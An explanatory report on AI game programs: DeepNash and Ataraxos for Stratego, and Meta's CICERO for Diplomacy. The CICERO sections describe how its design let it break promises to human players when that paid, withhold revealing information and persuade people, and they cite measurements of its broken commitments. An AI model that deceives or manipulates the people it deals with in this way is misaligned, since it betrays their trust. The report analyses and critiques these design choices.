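Programs had been beating professional poker players since 2017, and poker also involves hidden information and bluffing. Once some cards are face up and the players have made some bets, the best poker programs can treat the rest of the hand as a separate, smaller game. To solve it, a program needs the probability of every pair of cards that each player might hold. In Texas hold'em the list of possible pairs is short, and the hand ends after a few more bets.

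In Stratego, the same list would have more than 10^33 entries at the start of a game. A computer checking a billion arrangements a second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to check them all. A program cannot avoid this by analysing one part of the board at a time, because the hidden pieces all come from the same fixed set. If the enemy Marshal is revealed in a battle on the left, no piece on the right can be the Marshal, so attacks there become safer. A piece that has not moved may remain a possible Bomb for hundreds of moves, and how likely it is to be one late in the game depends on all the occasions when the opponent could have moved it and did not.

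Perolat and colleagues mainly blamed the length of the game for the failure of poker methods. A player may make hundreds of moves before winning, and it is hard to tell which helped. In an interview quoted in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers behind Ataraxos, instead emphasised the number of possible hidden positions. The two explanations led to different programs. DeepMind gave up search during play, and argued that modelling the opponent's hidden pieces early in the game would be "ineffective, if not impossible". Farina and his colleagues looked for a form of search that did not need to list every possible hidden position.

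### How DeepNash learned

DeepNash learned by self-play, in which strategies tend to cycle when information is hidden. Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the matching player chooses heads with probability 1/2 + u, and the other player with probability 1/2 + v. The matching player wins an average of 4uv pennies a round, so that player gains by raising u whenever v is positive, and the other player gains by lowering v whenever u is positive.

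Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step of size s in the direction that would have helped them. Then u becomes u + sv, and v becomes v − su. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 + s². With s = 0.1, it grows by 1 per cent per step. The players therefore circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it, even though each keeps correcting its mistakes against the other.

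DeepMind's solution was a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. It starts by choosing a reference strategy for each player and changing the rewards of the game. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player now receives

reward − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(σ(b) / σ_ref(b)).

Here π(a) is the player's probability of choosing a, π_ref(a) is the probability under the player's reference strategy, and σ and σ_ref are the same for the opponent. The number η sets the strength of the penalty. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference strategy does, and receives a bonus for choosing it less often. Suppose η is 0.5, the reference is an even split, and the matching player shows heads 80 per cent of the time. That player pays about 0.24 pennies on each head and receives about 0.46 on each tail, an average loss of about 0.1 pennies a round.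 These payments are between the two players, so the changed game is still zero-sum.

In the changed game, the penalty pulls both players back towards their references, so training settles at a fixed point instead of circling. This point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty changes the rewards. R-NaD therefore makes the fixed point the new reference and trains again. If the players reach an equilibrium of the original game, it becomes their reference, so the penalty there is zero and neither player has a reason to change strategy.

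The fixed points are easy to calculate in matching pennies. The table starts with η at 0.5 and reference strategies of 80 per cent heads for the matching player and 50 per cent for the opponent. Each cell gives the matching player's probability of showing heads, then the opponent's.

| Round | Reference | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 50% | 57%, 36% |
| 2 | 57%, 36% | 46%, 44% |
| 3 | 46%, 44% | 47%, 51% |
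| 4 | 47%, 51% | 50%, 51% |

In the first round, the opponent exploits the surplus of heads by showing more tails, and the matching player reduces the surplus. The distance from the equilibrium roughly halves each round.

Stratego is far too large to calculate a fixed point exactly, so DeepMind represented the strategy with a neural network and trained it for a long time against each reference before replacing the reference. The network learned to arrange the pieces and to move them. During a game, DeepNash drew its moves at random from the network's probabilities, without looking ahead. DeepMind also added some hand-written filters to discard very unlikely moves and remove certain obvious mistakes during play. These filters gave DeepNash a little human knowledge of Stratego, although its strategy came from self-play.

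DeepMind published a game in which DeepNash traded strong pieces for information. Early on, it gave up a Colonel and a Major (rank 7), while its human opponent lost no piece of rank 7 or above. But DeepNash had located the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors. It still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent, and it won.

### Had DeepNash mastered Stratego?

In its December 2022 announcement, DeepMind said that Stratego "has now been mastered" and that DeepNash had reached "a human expert level", which is a weaker claim.

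Part of the evidence for DeepNash's strength came from games against older programs, including several winners of the Computer Stratego World Championship. Its lowest win rate against any of them was 97.1 per cent, over 800 games. This confirmed that it was much stronger than earlier programs, but experienced people regularly beat those programs. Ataraxos later won between 97 and 99 games out of 100 against each of five old programs, about as well as DeepNash had done, although the two programs' results against strong humans were very different. Sokota and colleagues concluded that the old programs were useful only for a basic check.

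The more important test took place in April 2022 on the Gravon website. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games, or 84 per cent, which placed it in the top three of both the 2022 and all-time rankings. The standard error for 50 games is about five percentage points, so its true win rate against those opponents was probably between 74 and 94 per cent, and luck is unlikely to explain the result.

The quality of the opponents is a better reason to doubt DeepNash's result. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had already left Gravon for other sites, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. Third place means less in such a small field. They also describe DeepNash's opponents as far below the top human level. The opponents did not know that they were facing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly.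 Sokota and colleagues had a competing program to promote, but anyone can check the ranking list.

DeepMind reported no match against a reigning world champion. Vincent de Boer, a former champion, played against DeepNash but gave no score in his published comment. He said he expected it to "do very well" if it could enter the human World Championships.

In 2023 DeepNash played demonstration games at the World Championship, winning 19 and losing nine. Sokota and colleagues report that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer, who later faced Ataraxos. A score of 68 per cent against people attending a world championship supports the claim that DeepNash was an expert, but a program that had mastered the game would not have lost to most of the leading players. De Boer's forecast was too vague to mark as wrong, though he probably had a better result in mind.

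A later headline also suggests that "mastered" was premature. Almost four years after DeepMind's announcement, Slashdot ran a news item about Ataraxos titled *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

### How Ataraxos works

Ataraxos uses three neural networks. The set-up network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, taking account of those it has already placed. The move network chooses a piece and a destination, and estimates who will win. These two networks started with no knowledge of strategy and learned together from the results of self-play games, which began from the set-up network's arrangements.

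The belief network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it after the other two networks, on games that the finished program played against itself. They knew what every hidden piece was in those games, so they could correct each prediction. The network predicts the pieces one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account, such as which piece is the Marshal. This lets it produce complete, plausible arrangements without listing all 10^33 possibilities.

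Like DeepNash, Ataraxos avoided cycling by penalising departures from a reference strategy, but its designers did not keep replacing the reference. For the move network, it was always a player who picks a movable piece at random and then gives it a random legal move. The researchers made the penalty strong at first and gradually weakened it so that it distorted the game less. They made the learning steps smaller at the same time.

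Matching pennies again shows why the penalty and the step size have to change together. If the reference is an even split, adding the penalty changes the growth factor for the squared distance from 1 + s² to about (1 − sη)² + s². With steps of s = 0.1 and a penalty of η = 0.5, the factor is 0.91, and the players quickly approach the equilibrium. If the penalty falls to 0.04 with steps still at 0.1, the factor rises to 1.002, and the players drift outwards again. Cutting the steps to 0.01 lowers the factor to 0.9993, so the players approach the equilibrium, but slowly.

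The schedule for weakening the penalty mattered a great deal in Stratego. When the researchers weakened it too slowly, the program did not develop its full strength. Weakening it too quickly produced fast improvement at first, but the program then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

The researchers also saved computation by training only on moves that seemed to have turned out much better or much worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. It also helped the program learn more from the same number of games, though they could not fully explain why.

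During a game, Ataraxos searches before each move. It uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages that network's estimates of who is winning. In its main test, it ran 1,000 of these continuations, each 40 moves long (20 by each player), then raised the probabilities of the moves that had done well and drew its move at random according to the new probabilities. This took about 1.26 seconds a move on one graphics processor.

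This resembles how GIB dealt out the hidden cards in bridge, but it avoids strategy fusion, the error that made GIB evaluate plays as if it would guess correctly later. In Ataraxos's continuations, the move network chooses each player's moves using only what that player could know, so a simulated player who has not found the enemy Marshal must move without knowing where it is.

The researchers measured the effect of search with Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score. The move network alone was rated 2,095. Search raised the rating to 2,218, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67 per cent against the network alone. When the researchers replaced the trained belief network with one based on random play, the rating fell to 2,148, though the margins of error overlap slightly. Search clearly helped, and good estimates of the hidden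 pieces probably did too, contrary to DeepMind's doubts about modelling them.

Search could also do serious harm. In another test, the researchers let it ignore the move network's original probabilities and rely only on the new estimates. The rating dropped to 1,733, far below that of the network without any search. The estimates assumed that the opponent would play like Ataraxos, and a program that trusted them completely did badly against anyone who played differently. (Elo ratings are only a rough guide in Stratego, as Sokota and colleagues warn, because the randomness of good play can compress the differences between players.)

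### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer, from the Netherlands, had won four world and 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. He played 20 games against Ataraxos on Strategus, the main website for online competition. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, for a score of 85 per cent with draws counted as half. If the two sides had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been about one in 3,900. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach after each one, but this was an advantage for him. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could repeat any plan that worked.

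They also spread the games over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. De Boer, who had helped to build DeepNash, considered the program's fixed strategy a large handicap. Max Roelofs, three times a runner-up at the world championship, said that margins between top players are normally very small because everyone has to take risks. The Ataraxos website has recordings of all 20 games.

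This was a much better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon because Niemeijer knew he was playing a program, had money at stake and met the same opponent 20 times. The test's main weakness is that it involved only one person, and even a strong player can have a style that happens to suit an opponent.

Further games made this explanation less likely. From 1 to 3 August 2025, people attending the World Championship could play against Ataraxos, which won 38 games and lost two, according to the paper. (Infobae gives 39 wins, apparently by mistake.) Ataraxos thus won 95 per cent of its games, compared with 68 per cent for DeepNash two years earlier, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The comparison is only approximate because the two programs faced different mixtures of players. The researchers proposed a direct match, but DeepMind answered that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

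The researchers also used the same general method to build a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces, and tested it against three of the four top-ranked players. Without search, it beat the fourth-ranked player 29 wins to 17, the third-ranked 36 to 12, and Niemeijer, who was ranked first, 26 to 21. With search, it then beat Niemeijer 31 to 14. The remaining games in each 50-game series were draws. The margins were smaller than in the full game, partly because luck matters more with fewer pieces.

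People who played or watched Ataraxos noticed that it played differently from human experts. It put strong pieces near the front more often and placed more Bombs in the front two rows of its set-up. It avoided some common bluffs but used others that people thought too risky. It also more readily accepted a draw early in the game when attacking would have put it at a disadvantage. Its pieces were hard to identify from their movements, and it seemed unusually lucky to opponents.

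### What the two programs cost to train

DeepNash and Ataraxos differed even more in cost than in strength. All the figures in the table come from Sokota and colleagues, who estimated both costs at 2025 rental prices.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips | 16 Nvidia H100 processors, then 4 for the belief network |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, then 4 days |
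| Games of self-play | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |

The DeepNash estimate depends on one of its creators correctly remembering how long the training took and which generation of chip DeepMind used. Even if the estimate is twice the true figure, DeepNash cost nearly 200 times as much as Ataraxos. The totals cover only the final training runs, not salaries, failed experiments or the work of writing the programs, so developing Ataraxos from scratch would have cost more than $8,000.

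A large part of the saving came from better learning, since Ataraxos needed only about one-thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. The rest came from lowering the cost of each game. The researchers wrote a Stratego simulator that runs directly on graphics processors and can update millions of positions a second. They also used newer chips than DeepMind did, so some of the saving reflects general progress in hardware.

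### Dating the results and work since 2025

Stratego programs reached human level in April 2022, when DeepNash scored 84 per cent on the Gravon site. "Human level" here means comparable with strong players on Gravon. The 19 wins in 28 games at the 2023 World Championship support this date. DeepNash had not reached the level of the best humans.

Programs became superhuman in July 2025, a little over three years later. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) made the result public on 10 November 2025 and described the program's level as "vastly superhuman". A revised version appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*. Ataraxos beat the leading player so heavily that "superhuman" is a fair description, but that does not mean it plays perfectly. Niemeijer won a game, and 20 games may be too few for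 one person to find a subtle weakness. The researchers have released their code, so others can now use computers to look for one.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the result or a stronger Stratego program. Related work suggests that the approach may work beyond Stratego. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only part of the map. They used ordinary self-play on four graphics processors for seven days and, like the Ataraxos team, saved time by training only on the most informative moves. Their program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

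Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, relied more heavily on search. Their program, Obscuro, beat the world's best human player at Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. They said no program had become superhuman at a turn-based zero-sum game with more hidden information. Ataraxos has made that claim out of date, because Stratego hides far more. Ataraxos's search adjusts its strategy only once before each move, which limits how much it can gain from extra computing time. Sokota and colleagues suggest that Zhang and Sandholm's methods might remove this limit.

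## How CICERO was built to negotiate

DeepNash and Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing against themselves, without studying human games. When researchers at Meta AI tried the same approach on Diplomacy, the resulting program played poorly with people. CICERO, their negotiating program, therefore relied on records of human games at almost every stage. Its two main parts were a planner that chose its orders and a language model that wrote its messages. The planner built on three years of research on no-press Diplomacy.

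### From imitation to self-play

In 2019, *No Press Diplomacy* introduced DipNet, a neural network trained on 156,468 online games to predict the orders people would give. The network received the current position and the previous turn's orders, which indicated who was helping or attacking whom. It chose orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so that one unit could support another's move. When given a player's actual orders for the preceding units, it predicted the next order correctly 61 per cent of the time, but it predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly in only 23.5 per cent of cases.

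DipNet copied human players, including their mistakes, and did not look ahead. In 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* introduced SearchBot, which added search to a similar imitation network trained only on players with above-average ratings. Each turn, this network generated the most likely sets of orders for every player, usually up to five times as many sets as the player had units. SearchBot tested combinations of these sets by simulating the next two or three rounds of movement, with everyone following the imitation network, and then estimating each player's final score.

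SearchBot chose between the proposals by regret matching, a method that had worked well in poker. For each set of orders, the program keeps a running total of how much better the player would have done by choosing that set in every trial so far. In the next trial, it picks each set with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring any set whose total is negative. With seven players, this method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, but it worked in practice. SearchBot averaged 26.6 per cent of the score in 116 anonymous games, nearly four standard errors above the 14.3 per cent that an average player gets.

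In 2021 the same group did without human data. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* describes the resulting system, DORA. Its main difficulty was finding good orders among so many possibilities. In one position, Austria had only two sets of orders that would drive a French unit out of Tyrolia, and choosing at random would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore took sets of orders that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and added the most promising new set to those it was considering.

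DORA became superhuman in the two-player version of Diplomacy. Self-play had solved the problem of the enormous number of possible orders, at least when a player can have no allies.

### Why self-play failed with people

In seven-player games, a single program trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did badly against six programs trained on human data. If DORA had simply been stronger or weaker, it would have come out ahead in both tests or behind in both.

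The researchers concluded that DORA had learned an equilibrium that was incompatible with human play. For example, suppose people offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked, while copies of DORA have learned to offer one by leaving a border undefended. Another copy of DORA would treat the empty border as an offer, but a person might just invade. Bridge programs that invent their own bidding codes have the same problem with human partners.

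Results with DipNet had already suggested this. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that a version of DipNet with additional self-play training did better among other self-play programs and worse against programs that imitated people. The researchers later found that self-play without human data also did poorly in games with real people.

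More computing power would not have solved the problem. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper on CICERO, explains that self-play in a game that involves cooperation may settle on habits that people do not share, however long it runs. Language makes this worse. Earlier negotiating programs trained by self-play had completed their tasks in language that people could not interpret.

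### Improving on human play without leaving it

The remedy came from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They started with a network that imitates people and let a program depart from it when another move was worth enough. Their method, piKL, takes part of its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each player tries to maximise

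expected value − λ × (KL divergence from human play).

The number λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from human habits. If the values of the moves are fixed, the best compromise is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, τ(a) is its probability according to the human-imitation network, and Q(a) is its value. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the program divides the results by their total to make the probabilities add up to one.

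Suppose people choose a familiar move 80 per cent of the time and an unusual one 20 per cent of the time. The familiar move is worth 0 and the unusual one 1. With λ at 0.5, the familiar move gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, and the unusual one gets 0.2 × exp(2) ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.28 gives probabilities of about 0.35 for the familiar move and 0.65 for the unusual one.

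This mixture does better than either extreme. Copying people exactly earns an average of 0.2 and costs nothing. Always choosing the unusual move earns 1, but the penalty is about 0.8, which again leaves 0.2. The mixture earns 0.65 and pays about 0.24, leaving 0.41. Changing λ moves the balance:

| λ | Familiar move | Unusual but better move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

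A large λ keeps the program close to human play, while a small one makes it choose moves almost entirely by their expected value. But if the imitation network gives a move a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero for any λ, however good the move is.

DeepNash and Ataraxos also paid a penalty for departing from a reference strategy, but only to stop their training from going round in circles. In Diplomacy the reference contains information that the program needs to keep, namely what other people are likely to do and to expect. (Gabriele Farina worked on piKL and CICERO before Ataraxos.)

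In a real position, the value of a player's orders depends on what everyone else orders. The program therefore applies the formula to each player in turn, recalculates the values against the others' average play so far, and repeats. Jacob and colleagues found that in no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

Their chess results suggest that the two aims are compatible because good players look ahead, so a program that also looks ahead can predict their moves better. An imitation network predicted 53.2 per cent of the moves of players rated around 1900. Adding a search that stayed close to the network's choices raised this to 54.3 per cent and also made the program stronger.

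### Teaching the language model to follow a plan

CICERO's messages came from R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The model had first learned from text on the internet, and the researchers then trained it on games from webDiplomacy. They had 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with 12,901,662 messages between players.

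The model learned to predict each message from what its sender could see, including the board, recent orders and all the sender's conversations. It also received the sender's skill rating on a scale of one to five. During play, the researchers always set the rating to five so that the model would write like one of the better players (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

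A model trained this way can produce plausible Diplomacy talk, but the talk need not match what the program is going to do. Bakhtin and colleagues connected the two through "intents", each a set of orders for the sender and the recipient covering the current turn and a short period after it. If the model learns which messages go with which orders, a planner can supply the orders and the model can write a message to match.

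The records did not include players' intents. The orders that players eventually gave were a poor substitute, because a player might have lied in the message or changed plans after sending it. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to predict both players' orders from the conversation up to that message. Before each prediction, they added two invented messages, one from each player, confirming that they had entered their orders. This made the network predict what the players would do if they had just agreed.

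They also tried to keep lies out of this network's training data. After a broken promise, the victim is more likely to write something like "you lied to me last turn", so the researchers used the language model to estimate how likely such a complaint was after each turn, and dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest estimates. On 194 messages they had labelled by hand, the network's predictions included the right orders 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler version.

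The finished language model's messages clearly reflected its intents. In one test position, the planned orders had England landing an army in Belgium with French help, and the model asked France for support. When the researchers changed the plan so that England would help France into Belgium, the model offered support instead.

Two expert players rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. Using intents raised the share of messages consistent with the program's plan from 83 to 93 per cent, and the share the experts considered notably good from 29 to 37 per cent. Both experts were members of the research team and had picked positions they found interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary play.

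### How CICERO planned a turn

CICERO predicted the other six players' orders at the start of each turn and again whenever messages arrived. A network trained to imitate human players suggested likely orders based on CICERO's conversations. The planner could not rely on these suggestions alone, because a false message could easily skew them. In one position, the network gave England a 94 per cent chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the network switched to an 85 per cent chance of Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as evidence of one.

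CICERO used piKL to correct such errors, because piKL also takes into account whether the orders would benefit the player. CICERO did not try to detect lies directly, but if a neighbour promised peace and stood to gain a lot by attacking, the planner gave the attack a higher probability than the conversation alone would suggest.

People differ in how far they keep to their word, so CICERO modelled them with a mixture of six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, adjusted for how uncertain the position was. Suppose that breaking a promise would raise a player's expected share of the score by one percentage point, or 0.01. Before the adjustment, the largest λ increases the odds of a betrayal by only about 3 per cent, while the smallest multiplies them by about 22,000. The mixture therefore included players who mostly do what they have said and players who take any advantage they can get.

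CICERO made these predictions for one player at a time, because conversations in Diplomacy are private. If CICERO is playing Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, the planner should not predict that France will react, since France has not seen the message. But other players also make agreements that CICERO cannot see. Germany and France, for example, may have agreed on which of two provinces France will enter with German support. So when the planner combined its separate predictions, it gave more weight to sets of orders that tend to occur together.

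The planner used a network trained through self-play to estimate how good a position was. This training contained no messages, because simulating full conversations in millions of practice turns would have taken too much computation. Instead, a form of piKL kept the players' combined orders close to those in human games, where private negotiation had already influenced the orders. In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, CICERO scored 32.0 per cent with this network and 25.8 per cent with one trained only on human games.

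CICERO then chose the orders that would do best against its predictions, with a slight preference for what a person would do after the same conversations. It also chose orders to suggest to each player it might write to. It considered only orders that the other player was reasonably likely to accept and that a person might plausibly propose, and picked the ones best for CICERO. This usually ruled out absurd requests but still let CICERO steer the other player. The language model then wrote a message to fit both CICERO's own orders and the ones it had chosen for the other player.

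One position from the paper shows how a reply could change the plan. CICERO was playing France and had offered to end a fight with England. The researchers tried three possible replies:

- If England agreed and offered to withdraw its fleet from the English Channel, CICERO predicted an 85 per cent chance that it would do so. CICERO withdrew its own fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast.
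- If England refused because it did not trust France, CICERO put the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent. It kept its armies on the coast and attacked Edinburgh.
- If England agreed on condition that France also moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdrew the fleet but left the armies in place, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

CICERO played its most recent plan when the turn ended. In its games against people, players had only five minutes to negotiate, and CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. The researchers therefore ran its conversation with each player on a separate machine and used another machine to update its orders.

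Another network determined whether CICERO should message a player. The strongest 5 per cent of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as average players, so the researchers added rules that made CICERO send more messages, such as trying to contact everyone on each turn of the first two game years.

### Filtering the messages

Even with a plan to follow, the language model often generated nonsense, including references to moves that had never happened, contradictions and invented details about a personal life. Several filters checked each message before CICERO sent it.

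| Filter | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nonsense classifiers | Wrong places or numbers, replies that ignored the conversation, and similar errors | Caught 83% of nonsense in a test; rejected 53% of messages in live games |
| Intent check | Messages that made CICERO's planned orders seem less likely | Caught 65% of contradictory messages in a test, but also rejected 24% of the others |
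| Value filter | Messages likely to lead to a harmful response | Experts preferred the accepted messages 62% of the time |
| Word lists and simple rules | Insults, repetition, very short messages, and words such as "timezone" | Rejected 15.5% of a sample of 1,330 messages |

The researchers trained the nonsense classifiers on real messages and on corrupted versions of them. In some they changed a place name, so that an army went to Picardy instead of Paris. In others they hid half the words and filled the gaps using a weaker language model that had no information about the board. CICERO rejected a message if any one of the 16 classifiers rated it sufficiently likely to be nonsense.

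The value filter was meant to catch messages that made sense but were unwise to send, such as one telling an enemy where CICERO was about to attack. CICERO wrote eight possible messages and predicted how the recipient would act after each. If the choice of message noticeably affected CICERO's expected score, CICERO discarded the worst three and picked at random from the rest.

The evidence for these filters is weaker than the table suggests. The 65 per cent for the intent check means that it caught 13 of only 20 contradictory messages. Simulated games did not show a benefit from the nonsense filters. Against six programs that imitated people, CICERO scored slightly better without the filters, at 35.8 per cent. Brown and colleagues explain that these opponents became friendlier the more messages they received, almost regardless of the content, and that removing the filters let more messages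 through. People are less forgiving of nonsense, but the evidence for the filters comes from experts' judgements, not game results.

Some errors still got through. In a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move a unit to Venice. Later in the conversation it objected to the move, and Italy had to point out that CICERO had suggested it.

### What "honest" meant in CICERO's design

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they designed CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The planner therefore gave the language model the same orders that CICERO intended to play that turn. If the language model followed its instructions and the filters worked, a message about the current turn matched CICERO's plan when it was sent.

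CICERO's plan could change a minute after it sent a message. Suppose that CICERO, playing France, tells England that it will stay out of the Channel, and plans to do so. Germany then offers to help attack England. CICERO plans again, finds that attacking is now better, and orders its fleet into the Channel. The original message was honest in the researchers' sense, but CICERO still broke its promise to England, and nothing in its design required it to give a warning.

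The only direct incentive to keep a promise was a small weight, λ, that the planner put on choosing orders a person would give after the same conversation. For CICERO's own orders, λ was 0.003. If the imitation network gave the promised orders 100 times the probability of an attack, the planner subtracted 0.003 × ln(100), or about 0.014, from the attack's value relative to that of the promised orders. CICERO would therefore break the promise if it expected to gain more than about 1.4 percentage points of the total score. The planner also could not account for the trust CICERO would lose in later turns by breaking a promise, because the network that estimated the value of positions did not take the conversations as input.

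The design also allowed CICERO to withhold information. The value filter could discard a truthful message because it revealed too much, and CICERO could then send a vaguer one. To save time, CICERO planned only the current turn, so an imitation network supplied the future orders that its messages referred to. When CICERO discussed what it would do next year, it was usually describing what a person in its position might do, without having calculated whether those moves would serve its interests.

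## What CICERO's results showed and how they were received

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league against players who did not know it was a program. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and Meta announced that it played at a human level. Players and researchers have since disputed how much of this success came from negotiation, and whether CICERO was as honest as Meta claimed.

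### The league games

The league, played on webDiplomacy, allowed five minutes of negotiation each turn, which kept games to about two hours. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 a game. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent.

The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so an average player gets one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. CICERO's 25.8 per cent left 74.2 per cent for the other six players, or 12.4 per cent each on average. "More than double" is therefore correct as a comparison with its opponents, but CICERO's score was 1.8 times that of an average player.

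Forty games is a fairly small sample. The results of SearchBot, Meta's earlier no-press program, imply that a player's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. If CICERO's scores varied as much, the standard error of its average was about five points, which puts the average a little over two standard errors above 14.3%. The actual standard error was probably smaller, because the league games stopped in 1908, before most players could have won outright.

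CICERO ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Some of them had played only two or three games and could have finished above it by luck, so this ranking does not obviously overstate its skill. Among the 19 participants who had played at least five games, it came second. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants, but this is weaker evidence because the scoring favoured those who played more. Players could enter up to six games, with only their best three counting, and only six entrants played at least five.

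The conditions suited a program. Players could not see one another's usernames, so nobody could recognise CICERO from an earlier game in which it had broken a promise. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but not which games included a program. During play, nobody voiced a suspicion that a program was involved, though one person did in a chat after a game. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that CICERO had a model of human behaviour, while the humans had not adjusted to bots. He did not expect it to do well at the world championships, which have full-length turns.

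Short turns also helped CICERO. A person had five minutes to negotiate with six other players, while CICERO could hold all six conversations at once. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the errors that got past CICERO's filters because they were in a hurry and made similar mistakes. The researchers suggested longer negotiations as a harder test.

"Human-level" is a fair description of these results if it means comparable with the stronger regular players in a fast online league. The opponents were a mixed field of whoever had joined the league, so CICERO's average result against them is little evidence of how it would do against the best tournament players.

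### Negotiation or tactics

Mowshowitz based much of his view of CICERO on a video of one person playing against six copies of it. He thought its tactics were mediocre and its strategy worse, and that it did well largely because it talked a lot, which he considered the core skill of online Diplomacy. Players have little time, so a detailed message shows the recipient that the sender wants to work with them. Players also tend to send short messages, or none, to anyone they are about to attack. A program can write full answers to everyone for the whole game.

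One of CICERO's authors, who had finished third in that year's North American championship, replied in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The author said that expert players generally considered the program's tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue. The two also argued over a turn in which France had fought for Belgium instead of landing an army in England. An expert the author consulted preferred the attack on Belgium but said a landing in Wales was also reasonable. Mowshowitz, who had played only one tournament game, added the author's objections to his post.

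The author had better evidence than a single move, because in January 2022 Diplodocus, a no-press program from the same group, had come first in a 200-game tournament in which people knew that one player in each game was a bot. Diplodocus was a different program from CICERO, but its success shows that Meta's planning methods could beat people without conversation and without hiding that a program was playing.

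Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested CICERO's negotiation directly in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats. They told the human players that a computer was taking part and allowed ten minutes for each turn. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned orders. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false.

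CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had been equally likely to win, it would have won about 14 games on average and had only about a 1 per cent chance of winning 20 or more. It also finished with more supply centres, on average, than human players did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

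These results confirm that CICERO was strong even when people knew about it, but a person in these games typically faced four copies of the same program. Meta's earlier work had shown how badly one player can do when the other six share habits that differ from its own. The 20 wins therefore don't show how often a single CICERO would beat six people who were watching for it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by counting how often a player suggested an order that the recipient had not planned but then gave. They used a language program to extract the suggested orders from the messages. They also counted broken commitments, in which a player agreed to an order and then did something else.

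| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that worked | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

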